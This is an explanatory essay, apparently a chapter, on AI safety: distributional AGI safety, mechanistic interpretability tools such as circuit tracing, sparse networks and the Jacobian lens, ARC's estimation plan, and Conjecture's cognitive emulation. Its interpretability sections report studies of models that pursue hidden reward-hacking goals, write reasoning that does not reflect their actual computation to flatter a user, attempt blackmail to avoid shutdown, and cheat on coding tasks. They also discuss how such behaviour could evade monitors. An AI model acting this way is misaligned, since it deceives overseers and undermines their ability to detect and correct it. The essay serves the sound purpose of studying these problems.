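Seven months before the attack, *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), had argued that researchers were paying too little attention to groups of agents. The paper builds on Drexler's picture of many services. In its "patchwork AGI hypothesis", general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. For example, four agents together produce a financial report that none of them could have produced by itself. One searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results.

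A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a network of agents may have no developer and no release date. Its abilities might grow gradually as people add agents, or jump when someone introduces a better way of assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, and for clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information over a long time. Responsibility would also be hard to assign, because so many agents and owners contribute to each result.

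They propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade services, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole system, and regulation. No layer has to be perfect, as long as the layers don't tend to fail together. They also observe that agents may coordinate better if they are copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. But that similarity also makes it easier for the agents to collude, which is awkward for anyone who wants to follow Drexler's advice.

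*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the patchwork hypothesis and identifies the same gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the system they form. It calls for monitoring that could detect general intelligence in a network as well as in a single model, and for safety certificates that don't disadvantage agents that comply with the rules. Like the four layers, this plan still needs testing.

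Insulation is probably the most immediately useful part of the DeepMind proposal. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the agents' market apart from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, let agents get outside data only through approved channels, and have people verify the agents' outputs before they affect the real world. OpenAI had also tried to separate its agents from one another and from the outside world, but the agents still shared a service. Insulation has to cover everything that agents share, including services that nobody thinks of as a way to communicate.

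## Can a trained black box be opened and understood?

Monitoring and insulation limit what components can do together, but they don't make the trained models any easier to understand. Whether people can look inside a model and understand it, as the critics want, depends on what counts as understanding.

### Four standards

Imagine that researchers open up the component that reads a design document's chapter on the roof and lists the risks. They could aim for four different results:

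- Finding a feature means identifying some internal activity that has a meaning, such as a pattern that appears whenever the text mentions a beam.
- Explaining a behaviour means showing how the model reached a particular answer, such as why it listed the main beam as a risk.
- Ruling out a kind of behaviour means showing that the model never does a certain thing, such as noticing a serious risk and deliberately leaving it off the list.
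- Bounding the model means setting limits on everything it could do with any input it might receive.

Researchers need only one success to find a feature or explain a behaviour, but to rule a behaviour out they have to account for everything in the model that could produce it, including on inputs nobody has tried. The critics' argument requires at least ruling behaviours out, because the worry about large opaque components is that one of them might do something dangerous that nobody foresaw. Knowing that a component has a concept of beams doesn't remove that worry.

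Limiting a component's access reduces how much researchers need to understand about it. A component that has no tools and can only return a list of risks can't break into a network itself, so researchers might only have to show that it doesn't falsify the list.

### Splitting activity into features

For each token, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called activations. The individual neurons that produce them are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many neurons.

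A layer with two neurons can represent three concepts by giving each one its own direction on a plane, 120 degrees from the others. If only one concept is present, a reading along its direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives cos 120°, or −½. These readings are enough for the network to distinguish the concepts, but someone who looks at one neuron at a time sees a mixture of concepts.

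Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way to separate the concepts again. They train a second network to reproduce what the neurons in each layer contribute. It has many more units than the original has neurons, but training keeps nearly all of them switched off at any moment by minimising

reconstruction error + λ × (penalty for active units)

where a larger λ means fewer active units. The researchers call these units features, and they label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it. Their largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are typically active at one token.

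The features can then stand in for the neurons while researchers trace a calculation. For a given prompt, they hold the model's attention fixed (attention is the mechanism that moves information between tokens). The direct influence of feature s on feature t is then

activity of s × strength of the connection from s to t

and adding up all such influences gives the total input to t. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the features that matter most to the answer. This usually removes nine-tenths of them and about a fifth of the explanation.

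Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to find out how Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Alongside this two-step reasoning, the model also used a shortcut, a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. To check the explanation against the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

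The method can also show that a model's written reasoning is false. In one test, Haiku had to work out a cosine and multiply it by five, and the user said he had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 as if it had calculated it, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would have had trouble noticing this.

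These explanations cover individual behaviours. Lindsey and colleagues came closer to studying a whole class of behaviour when they examined a model that other researchers had trained to have a secret goal. The model tried to get high scores from the automatic graders used in training by exploiting their known faults, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, and it had learned not to talk about this. One feature for these faults was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the conversation format. Suppressing the features related to the faults cut the chance that the model would add an unrequested rhyme to a poem from about 48% to about 12%.

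When someone asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", mostly through connections that did not involve the features representing the graders' faults. Training had also given it a simple habit of mentioning chocolate. Researchers could therefore find the secret goal, follow its effects and still miss another route to the same behaviour. They also knew the goal beforehand, which a developer investigating a new model would not.

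### What the explanations leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Researchers can measure the gap by replacing all the neurons with features and checking whether the model's output stays the same. Ameisen and colleagues did this with a small 18-layer model, on text where the original predicted the next token correctly but without great confidence. The two versions agreed on the most likely token 50% of the time. For a single prompt, researchers can force exact agreement by correcting for the features' errors, but nobody can interpret the corrections.

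In one case, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with misspellings and erratic capital letters. Haiku refused, but the trace for the user's words consisted almost entirely of corrections, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't find out why. This failure is serious because attackers choose unusual inputs on purpose.

The method also can't explain why a model attends to one thing rather than another, because it holds attention fixed. Haiku was given three possible dates for the end of the Second World War and chose option B, 1945. The trace showed that it had identified B as the correct option, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right date. A trace also normally leaves out inactive features, although these can matter too. Haiku's default is to treat a question as one it can't answer, and features for a familiar subject switch that default off. To explain why it made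 up an answer, researchers may need to search tens of millions of features for one that should have been active and wasn't.

The features can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a harmful pattern is active at one token in a million in the text used to train them. Missing it would add only a millionth of the error at that token to the average error, so training puts almost no pressure on the second network to learn a feature for it, and none if the pattern's trigger never appears in that text. A set of features can therefore reproduce nearly everything a model normally does and still omit the harmful behaviour a safety researcher is looking for.

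Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues surveyed such difficulties in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedures a network has learned. The survey divides the work into splitting the network into parts, describing what the parts do and checking the descriptions, and it identifies unsolved problems at every stage. Ameisen and colleagues likewise say their own labels for features are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active.

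### Networks with few connections

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the mixture of concepts from forming. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and set all but the strongest connections to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand connections remained. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated calculations.

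The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level, replacing each removed part's activity with its average. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit selects a single or a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. One of its neurons detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Across the tasks, a model could do each one with only its circuit working normally, and did badly when the researchers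 disabled just that circuit.

Gao and colleagues predicted a mistake a model would make by studying its circuit for counting brackets. To tell a nested list from a flat one, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. In a simplified version, one open bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list can look flatter than a short flat one. When the researchers tested the full model on longer lists, it made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding the mechanism let them predict how the model would behave on inputs they hadn't tried, which is what people would need to do for dangerous behaviour.

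But these explanations cover only the chosen tasks. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main parts and the rest of the network, and the other 32 do something else. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training data. The researchers chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and explaining each one took a researcher about a day.

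Sparsity severely reduces a model's ability. For a network of a given total size, removing more connections makes the circuits easier to interpret but the model worse at predicting code. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of working connections the same improves both interpretability and prediction. However, Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of working connections, far fewer than commercial models have, without losing interpretability. They call the models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model together with layers that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model, to help explain the ordinary one, but the results are preliminary.

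*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single connections. It reports that people can interpret a substantial share of the non-zero connections individually, far more than in ordinary models, while those set to zero need no explanation. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain a whole network and not just selected circuits. But one connection can play different roles in many circuits, and even if every connection were explained, researchers would still have to work out what they do together.

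### Reading the words a model might say

Another method gives up on explaining everything and looks for the thoughts a model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), published in July. For each layer, they calculate

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Each number in J measures how much a small change in one activation at that layer changes one final activation, at the same token or a later one. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts to capture what an activation generally makes the model output. To read a new prompt, they multiply the current activations by J and apply the model's usual last step, which turns activations into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of words the model is inclined to output at some point,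 even if it never does.

They call this the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for "spider" with that for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, replacing the unspoken step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time. When a larger model, Opus 4.5, calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, first 21, then 42, then 49 came to the top of the list in successive layers. Researchers can therefore sometimes read intermediate steps that a model works through in a single pass but doesn't write down.

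About 25 words are active at once. Together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but they have a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In a test on 90 questions, the researchers split the activity for each unspoken step into the part the lens can read and the rest. Replacing the readable part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Replacing the rest did so 28% of the time, but only 6% of the time when they held the readable part fixed.

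However, some abilities don't depend on the readable part of a model's activity. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its readable activity. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The lens has also produced findings that matter for safety. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the activity for words that showed it suspected a test, the model stated in its reasoning that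 the situation was a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

The model's good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising the test. In most of the altered runs it still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Suppressing activity changes the model being tested, so the 7% rate doesn't estimate how often the original model would blackmail a real executive. Developers can still use the method to investigate results like Apollo's for Astra, where good behaviour was hard to interpret because the model often suspected a test.

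Gurnee and colleagues also examined the Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved more widely. They gave several versions of it 40 ordinary coding requests and made each reply begin with "I". At that word, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the versions that had learned about cheating, and almost none of these words in a clean version. They found no such signal on requests unrelated to coding, which fits the model's behaviour, since its misconduct was by then limited to coding. But an inspector who tried only ordinary conversation would have missed it.

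Training can change what the lens shows. The researchers took unfinished tasks, added a question asking the model to reflect on its principles, and trained a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, only on the reflections. Afterwards, it was more honest about having invented software bugs, even when it wasn't asked to reflect. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more active. Suppressing those words raised the score to 0.22, which is good evidence that the words in the lens help produce the behaviour. But it also shows how Christiano's warning about retraining could apply, since training a model until alarming words disappeared from the lens might only teach it to do the same thing in a way the lens can't read.

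Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that watching these words is enough to catch a misaligned model. Bad behaviour that has become automatic with practice may bypass them, as fluent Spanish does. The basic lens can name only concepts that have a single token of their own, so a plan without a short name may not appear clearly. Its output is also only a list, which doesn't show how the model relates "spider", "legs" and "eight". If "blackmail" is on the list, the model may be considering it, rejecting it or expecting it from someone else. In the first third of the layers, the words are mostly meaningless.

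Once someone has calculated J, using the lens takes little compute, since each reading needs one multiplication per layer. Outsiders can try it, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The lens looks very useful as a warning system, but an empty reading doesn't rule out a problem.

### Estimating behaviour without trusting tests

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead wants to use a model's structure to calculate how often it would do something catastrophic, and then train the model to reduce that number. People wouldn't have to understand each step of the calculation. One of ARC's researchers describes this plan but says he speaks only for himself.

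Ordinary testing can't provide a model's failure rate when failures are rare. If a model fails on one input in a billion, testers need about three billion random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. And a model that recognises tests might never fail in one. ARC therefore looks for methods that never assume untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. This rule also applies to the parts of a model. If two neurons are active together on 100 inputs, researchers can't assume that they are usually active together.

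The ARC researcher illustrates this by asking how many of the whole numbers up to 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 530 do and 470 don't. An ordinary survey estimate would be about 53%. The alternative starts from a reason to expect that even and odd are equally common and that one number's result is no evidence about another's. The 1,000 results then change the estimate only for the numbers checked. Those include 30 more even results than the expected 500, so the estimated share rises by 30 divided by 2^30, from 50% to about 50.000003%.

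The second estimate could be badly wrong if its assumptions are false. ARC hopes that whenever such an assumption fails, there is a structural reason that people or programs can find and add to the calculation.

The same approach works on parts of a network. Suppose that a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the neuron replaces negative numbers with zero. Its average output is

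1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40

and nobody has to run the neuron to find this out. ARC has an algorithm that carries descriptions of this kind from layer to layer through a simple type of network. For networks with random connections, it estimates the average output more efficiently than running many inputs does. ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every type of network. It calls this the Matching Sampling Principle.

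A trained network isn't random, though. Training adds the structure that makes it useful or dangerous, and recovering that structure afterwards may be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If a network's parameters could hide its workings in the same way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to record new structure as it forms during training. Unlike the usual approach of opening a finished black box, this would require the developer's cooperation from the start.

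Much of ARC's plan doesn't exist yet. The ARC researcher says they don't fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate. ARC has done little work on realistic inputs, which are much messier than bell curves, and less on defining which outcomes should count as good. He also can't explain how ARC would detect when a model had produced a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons, although being able to do so was once a central hope. Of the methods discussed here, only ARC's is directly intended to rule out or bound dangerous behaviour, and it is also the furthest from working on a real model.

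### How much certainty is realistic?

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers should stop expecting interpretability to provide high confidence that a very capable system is safe. Its tools make errors and miss things, and failing to find deception doesn't prove that there is none. He thought a capable model could also fool people testing it from the outside, so he recommended using interpretability as one of several imperfect protections. Later in 2025, his team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems with whichever method works best, even a simple one.

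This seems a fair description of what the J-lens can do. Suppose behavioural tests miss a dangerous model 20% of the time and an internal inspection misses it 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, both miss it only 6% of the time. That would justify giving a component somewhat more work or access than tests alone would, but not unlimited trust. The advantage shrinks if the same models tend to escape both checks.

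Carlsmith questions whether people need to see inside a system before they can trust it. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although he has never examined his friend's brain. Developers can also run far more experiments on an AI than anyone could on a person. They can test it in a huge range of harmless situations and see how its behaviour changes when they alter its training. But an AI, unlike a friend, may have been through a training process that rewarded it for seeming trustworthy. Carlsmith accepts that an AI could deliberately mislead its testers, and he expects the best approaches to combine experiments on behaviour with some examination of the system's internals.

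He also says that part of what networks compute may have no explanation short enough for people to follow. Better tools wouldn't solve that problem. Besides interpretability and open agency, the only other route to transparency he lists is to stop using systems of this kind and develop AI that is easier to understand.

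## Can capable systems be built from parts that are understood from the start?

Carlsmith's remaining option is to build AI in a way that doesn't require anyone to work out afterwards how it thinks. People build bridges, air conditioners and most ordinary software this way, and they know what each part does because they chose it for that purpose. Nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable AI system like this.

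### Search and design

In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint distinguishes two kinds of engineering. In search, a developer defines a score and has a computer try or adjust huge numbers of candidates until one scores well. Training a neural network is an example. In design, people start with materials they understand and build from them in stages.

Flint's example is a program that sorts lists of whole numbers from smallest to largest, for a job in which one mistake would kill many people. Training a network to do this is about as easy as training gets, because the developer knows exactly what a sorted list is, can generate unlimited examples and knows what kind of input to expect. But even if the network passed every test, Flint wouldn't dare to use it. Every set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and he couldn't be sure what the network would do beyond them.

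There are too many lists to test, even short ones. Ten numbers between 0 and 999 can form 1,000^10, or 10^30, possible lists, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 32 trillion years. Someone who writes the program herself can rely on a short argument instead. Suppose her program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each in its proper place among those already sorted. A list of one number is always in order. If the first n numbers are in order and the program inserts the next one correctly, then the first n + 1 are in order too. This argument covers lists of every length, and she only has to check the insertion step. To trust the network as much, Flint would have to take it apart layer by layer, write down what each piece seemed to do, and then check whether the pieces together formed a correct sorting method.

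Flint describes design as alternating between construction and factorization. Construction means putting parts together until something works, and factorization means dividing the result into pieces that each have a simple and accurate description, so that the builder can forget the details. Flint calls a piece together with its description an abstraction layer. Someone building a shed needs to know that a length of timber is strong enough and that she can cut it, but not how the sawmill produced it. Programmers who only construct end up with tangled code that they can't safely change, while those who divide up a system before building any of it tend to choose the wrong pieces because they don't yet understand the problem.

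Search constructs a system without factoring it into parts that people can understand. Very few of the programs that could do a job are easy to understand, and nothing in ordinary training favours them. Flint expects that even if a network started out well organised, nearly every adjustment would make it less so. The sparse networks described earlier are an attempt to change what training favours, but they are still produced by search.

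A good description of a component's job doesn't make the component understandable. A network that classifies pictures as cats or dogs has a very simple description (a picture goes in and a label comes out), and other programs can use it without further explanation, so it counts as an abstraction layer. Flint sets a higher standard for what he calls a comprehensible artifact. Its parts must be comprehensible too, and so must their parts, with only a limited amount of work joining each level to the next. A car meets this standard, but Drexler's services, like the network, have clearly described jobs and don't meet it.

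Developers could also look for models that are simple enough to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Flint discusses, argues that such models could replace most black boxes with little or no loss of accuracy. Many models fit any finite set of data almost equally well, and she expects at least one of them to be simple. One of her examples uses three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years. Her argument is persuasive for predictions from a short table of facts, but much less so for translation or scientific research, where nobody has found such rules.

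Flint would accept a complicated model if it came with an accurate manual, but he wants developers to create the two together. He was disappointed by one attempt at this, in which Mike Wu and colleagues trained a network to make medical predictions that a series of yes-or-no questions could usually reproduce. On one task, the questions gave the same answer as the network in 85% to 90% of cases. The questions matched the network's answers without showing how it reached them, and they were no help in the remaining cases, where a doctor would most want an explanation.

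### When a designed system learns

Flint made a related argument in a companion essay about what Christiano calls inaccessible information. Suppose that people who have never heard of Newton's laws train a network to predict where the planets will be. The network may have captured the law of gravity, but they can't read the law off its parameters. They could also train it to explain itself, but they don't know the right explanation, so they can only reward explanations that sound plausible. Flint concluded that they would have to see how the model works, and that people should take design seriously as an alternative to search.

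One reader objected that a designed system might not stay understandable for long. Suppose an AI's makers understand every part of it when they switch it on, and it then reads a book. If it learns ideas that its makers didn't have, it now contains something that a learning process found, much like any other black box. Flint replied that people could still design the basic architecture, while the finished AI would probably use search to explain what it observes and to make plans. The reader spent most of his time studying an AI of roughly this kind, with a hand-written learning method, and said that the safety problems were still very hard.

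The objection seems right, because developers already understand the rules by which a neural network learns, having written them, but don't understand the trained network. Designing a system from understood parts would help more if the system stored what it learned in a form that people could read, such as short programs.

### Cognitive emulation

In 2023, Conjecture proposed cognitive emulation, or CoEm, which would build systems that copy the steps of human thinking rather than the brain's neurons. A chess program built this way would play well because it worked through a position as a good human player does. Ordinary code or a neural network could carry out a step, as long as nothing unexplained happened in the background.

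Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which normally prevents certain memory errors. A programmer who needs to bypass this protection has to mark the code "unsafe", so everyone knows where such an error could be. Conjecture wants developers to mark any remaining Magic (computation that nobody understands) in the same way.

Conjecture also wants to keep the system's abilities within a human range. Laws and institutions have developed around what people can do and how they usually fail, and no one has comparable experience with machines of unknown ability. As a test, Conjecture suggests that cognitive emulations should be able to replace the people in a plan without changing much about how the plan works. It hopes that careful users could speed up research on controlling more powerful AI with these systems, but it doesn't claim that the systems could stop a malicious user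 or that people are reliably good. A reader doubted that people know how to build safe institutions even out of humans, citing companies racing to develop AI.

Keeping a system within the human range is also harder than it sounds, because many fast copies of a system with human abilities could do far more than any person. Connor Leahy, who led Conjecture, said in an interview that someone could probably make a cognitive emulation superhuman just by changing some variables, and that the safety argument would then fail. The limit therefore depends on the people who control those variables.

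Another difficulty is that people don't understand much of their own thinking. Conjecture itself counts a lot of human intuition as Magic. Programmers can't turn knowledge into code if people can't put it into words, as with the translators mentioned earlier. For now, a trained network usually has to supply the missing steps.

### From one-line programs to human reasoning

In December 2024, Leahy and Alfour set out a roadmap for building capable systems from parts that are understood from the start. It has five phases, although they expected to work on several at once. The roadmap also appeared as Conjecture's *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*.

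The first phase is to make it easy to write small programs that use language models. Conjecture built a platform for this, Tactics. A program on it, called a tactic, could be a single line that asked a model to name a random fluffy mammal. The platform handled databases, logins and servers, and any other program could call the tactic.

In the second phase, Conjecture would develop a programming language built around model calls. It already had an early version, CTAC, inspired by Ltac, a language for directing the proof-checking program Coq. Ltac has a command that attempts a step and restores the earlier state of the proof if the step fails. Conjecture wanted similar commands for models. One would examine the record of a running program and, if something looked wrong, pause the program until a person had checked it. Another would turn a record of past steps into a new tactic.

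The third phase extends the system to many more tasks of about the same difficulty. Conjecture took inspiration from Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing short programs called skills. New skills could use old ones, so the system learned by adding readable code, without changing the network. This partly answers the objection about the AI that reads a book, because people can review a skill before it runs, watch it while it runs and study the record afterwards.

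But Voyager's collection of skills became untidy. It contained sensible programs such as "mineCoalOre", but also ones such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2". That name suggests a second attempt at a task Voyager could have done by running "mineCoalOre" five times. In Flint's terms, GPT-4 was better at construction than at factorization, which he considers the more mysterious part of design. GPT-4 is an old model, so this doesn't show how well a current one would organise its code.

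Some tasks, such as writing in a particular style, are unsuitable for code. In the fourth phase, developers would therefore teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check what else the model had learned, and undo any unwanted changes. Ideally they would start with an "empty language model", trained on patterns but not on facts. Conjecture couldn't afford to build one and worked on fine-tuning existing models instead. It claimed significant progress but called the research highly speculative. Betley and colleagues' model became misaligned after training on insecure code, which shows why developers would want this kind of control and how far they are from having it.

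The last phase is cognitive emulation, in which large systems would reason in human ways that people can follow and audit. Mathematicians mostly teach one another their tricks in conversation, and one milestone would be to turn those tricks into software that anyone can reuse. Leahy and Alfour put off explaining what human cognition is and how to achieve it.

### Rebuilding one task

The roof chapter of the earlier design document shows what the first three phases could change. An engineer could write a program that checks whether the main beam can carry its load, instead of asking a model to list the risks in one call. The figures here are invented. A kilonewton (kN) is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms.

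| Step | What does the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the sentences about the roof's load and area | Model call | Three sentence numbers |
| Copy the figures from those sentences | Model call, while ordinary code checks that the figures appear there | Snow 1.5 kN and roofing 0.5 kN per square metre, over 15 square metres |
| Calculate the total load | Ordinary code | (1.5 + 0.5) × 15 = 30 kN |
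| Find the beam's rated load | Model call, with the same check | 25 kN |
| Compare the two loads | Ordinary code | 30 is more than 25, so report the beam |

The engineer can understand the calculation completely, as with the sorting program. The model calls are still black boxes, but each can return only a sentence number or a figure that is in the document, so they can do little that is unexpected. They can still cause a serious mistake that leaves the roof unsafe even though the code works perfectly. If the first call chooses a sentence about a sheltered porch, where the snow load is only 0.5 kN per square metre, the total comes to 15 kN and the program approves the beam.

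A larger problem is that the program checks the beam only because the engineer knew that beams can fail. It won't check whether a blocked drain could flood a flat roof unless she writes a check for that too. She could add a call that prompts the model for other things that might go wrong. But reading the whole chapter and identifying dangers that nobody had listed may be the most valuable part of the job, and it would all happen inside the model.

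Cognitive emulation therefore faces the same dilemma at each model call. It does help, because moving work into code leaves less for the model to do, and restricting the model's answers limits the harm it can cause. But the remaining calls still have to be small enough to be safe, and dividing the search for new dangers into smaller calls would require knowing how good engineers think of those dangers. The calls also run on a general model, which has the same abilities however small the job. Conjecture could avoid the dilemma only if its later phases produced models whose contents people understood, or if ordinary code could eventually do everything important.

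In a discussion of the roadmap, one of its authors came close to conceding this. He said no theory predicts which problems ordinary code can solve and which need something like a neural network, and he didn't expect anyone to find one soon. Until then, he proposed using as much code as possible and limiting the neural parts as tightly as possible. He also didn't think the neural parts had to be language models, and hoped better kinds might exist.

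### Criticism of the plan

Readers complained early on that the plan lacked detail. In 2023, Conjecture withheld most technical information because it thought other developers were racing to build AI that was as powerful and general as possible. One reader observed that Conjecture had described little more than small modules whose communication people could inspect. He added that if Conjecture kept the finished system private, outsiders would have to take its safety on trust, as with a black box. The roadmap gave much more detail about programming tools, but not about how to emulate human thinking.

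Another reader thought that Conjecture was leaving the hard part until last. He said it was creating more ways to control how an AI system develops and hoping that a theory of how to use them would follow. He asked how the plan would deal with the usual alignment problems, such as ensuring that a system keeps the same goals when its understanding of the world changes, or that it lets people interrupt it. Researchers might make progress with small, readable programs and still learn nothing about systems capable enough for these problems to matter.

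The roadmap's author answered that he hoped to make such problems irrelevant more than to solve them. If developers can't be sure how a system will behave, they can decide not to build it and work on one they understand better. He also expected more basic explanations to replace talk of an AI's goals, just as someone who fully understood cell biology might not need psychology to predict what a person will do. The reader replied that a simpler theory often remains useful after a more detailed one is found, as Newton's physics did, and that he expected the same of goals. The reader seems to be right about current systems. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack explained much of it by what the agents were trying to achieve, although nobody understood the networks behind them.

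They also disagreed about Conjecture's claim that the same methods will make AI both beneficial and safe. The reader said that developers often give up legibility, people's ability to follow how a system works, to make it more capable. The author replied that anyone who did this would no longer be following the plan. He considered choosing illegible capabilities a political problem, not a technical one. The reader thought it was a bad idea to rely on governments for this, because the boundary between legible and illegible systems is vague and companies have huge incentives to cross it.

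The plan therefore depends on legible systems being nearly as good as illegible ones, or on governments preventing companies from building illegible ones. Leahy and Alfour openly assume that people will decide not to go straight to superintelligence, so they aren't offering cognitive emulation as a way to win a race against less careful developers, which Soares would require.

### Can design compete with training?

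The record so far favours training. One of Flint's critics said that very smart people spent much of AI's history trying to engineer sophisticated systems without search, and that this didn't go very well until they used search on a very large scale. Conjecture gives an example against its own approach. The chess computer Deep Blue required a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, a later program that learned to play by training and is in some ways simpler.

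People did, however, design AlphaZero's procedure for looking ahead, while a trained network suggests and evaluates moves. Its successor, MuZero, learned more of the process, but according to another of Flint's readers it performed only somewhat better. If so, developers may be able to keep some designed parts without losing much performance. Flint said the same mixture was common in self-driving cars, where people design much of the system and use training for perception and parts of the planning. But developers can't use the designed parts to explain why the trained parts produce particular outputs.

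Christiano agreed that the success of design in other fields was a reason for hope, although search was badly outperforming it in AI. He was optimistic mainly because future designers may be AI systems. In *Search versus design*, Flint calls for research towards AI systems that can do this work. People can speed up training by adding computing power, but design is still limited by how fast people can think.

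To find out what a computer would have to imitate, Flint spent about five hours writing a small program and stopped every ten minutes to note how he was working. He mostly seemed to be following recipes he already knew rather than comparing many possible solutions. An online service returned an error that he took for a problem with his login. He learned only by experimenting that the service gave the same error for any project that didn't exist yet. His idea of what the program should do also became clearer as he built it. An automated designer would therefore have to experiment with the tools it uses and revise its aims as it worked.

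People might not need to understand the AI that designs a system. If a black box wrote the sorting program, the argument about inserting numbers would be just as sound, and the program would run without the black box. Having AI write programs that people or proof-checking software can verify is probably the best prospect for building capable systems from understood parts, but it requires a precise standard of correctness. Nobody can write down such a standard for telling cats from dogs, let alone for giving good strategic advice.

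Code can also become too complicated to understand. Leahy and Alfour retell a former Oracle programmer's account of the company's database software, which has millions of lines of code. No one knows how it all works, so programmers run millions of tests after changing a single line, and thousands usually fail. An AI that writes code faster than people can organise it could produce code that is just as hard to understand much sooner.

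### What became of Conjecture

In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, so the company won't settle these questions. He also announced that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. ControlAI is a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence. His move fits the view that the choice between legible and illegible AI is political.

By then, Conjecture had released Tactics and an early version of CTAC, and had described internal debugging tools and fine-tuning research. It doesn't appear to have published a working cognitive emulation, an empty language model or a test of its methods against an ordinary model on the same tasks. Its closure leaves the plan's most important claims untested, but it isn't strong evidence that the idea can't work, because companies close for many reasons.
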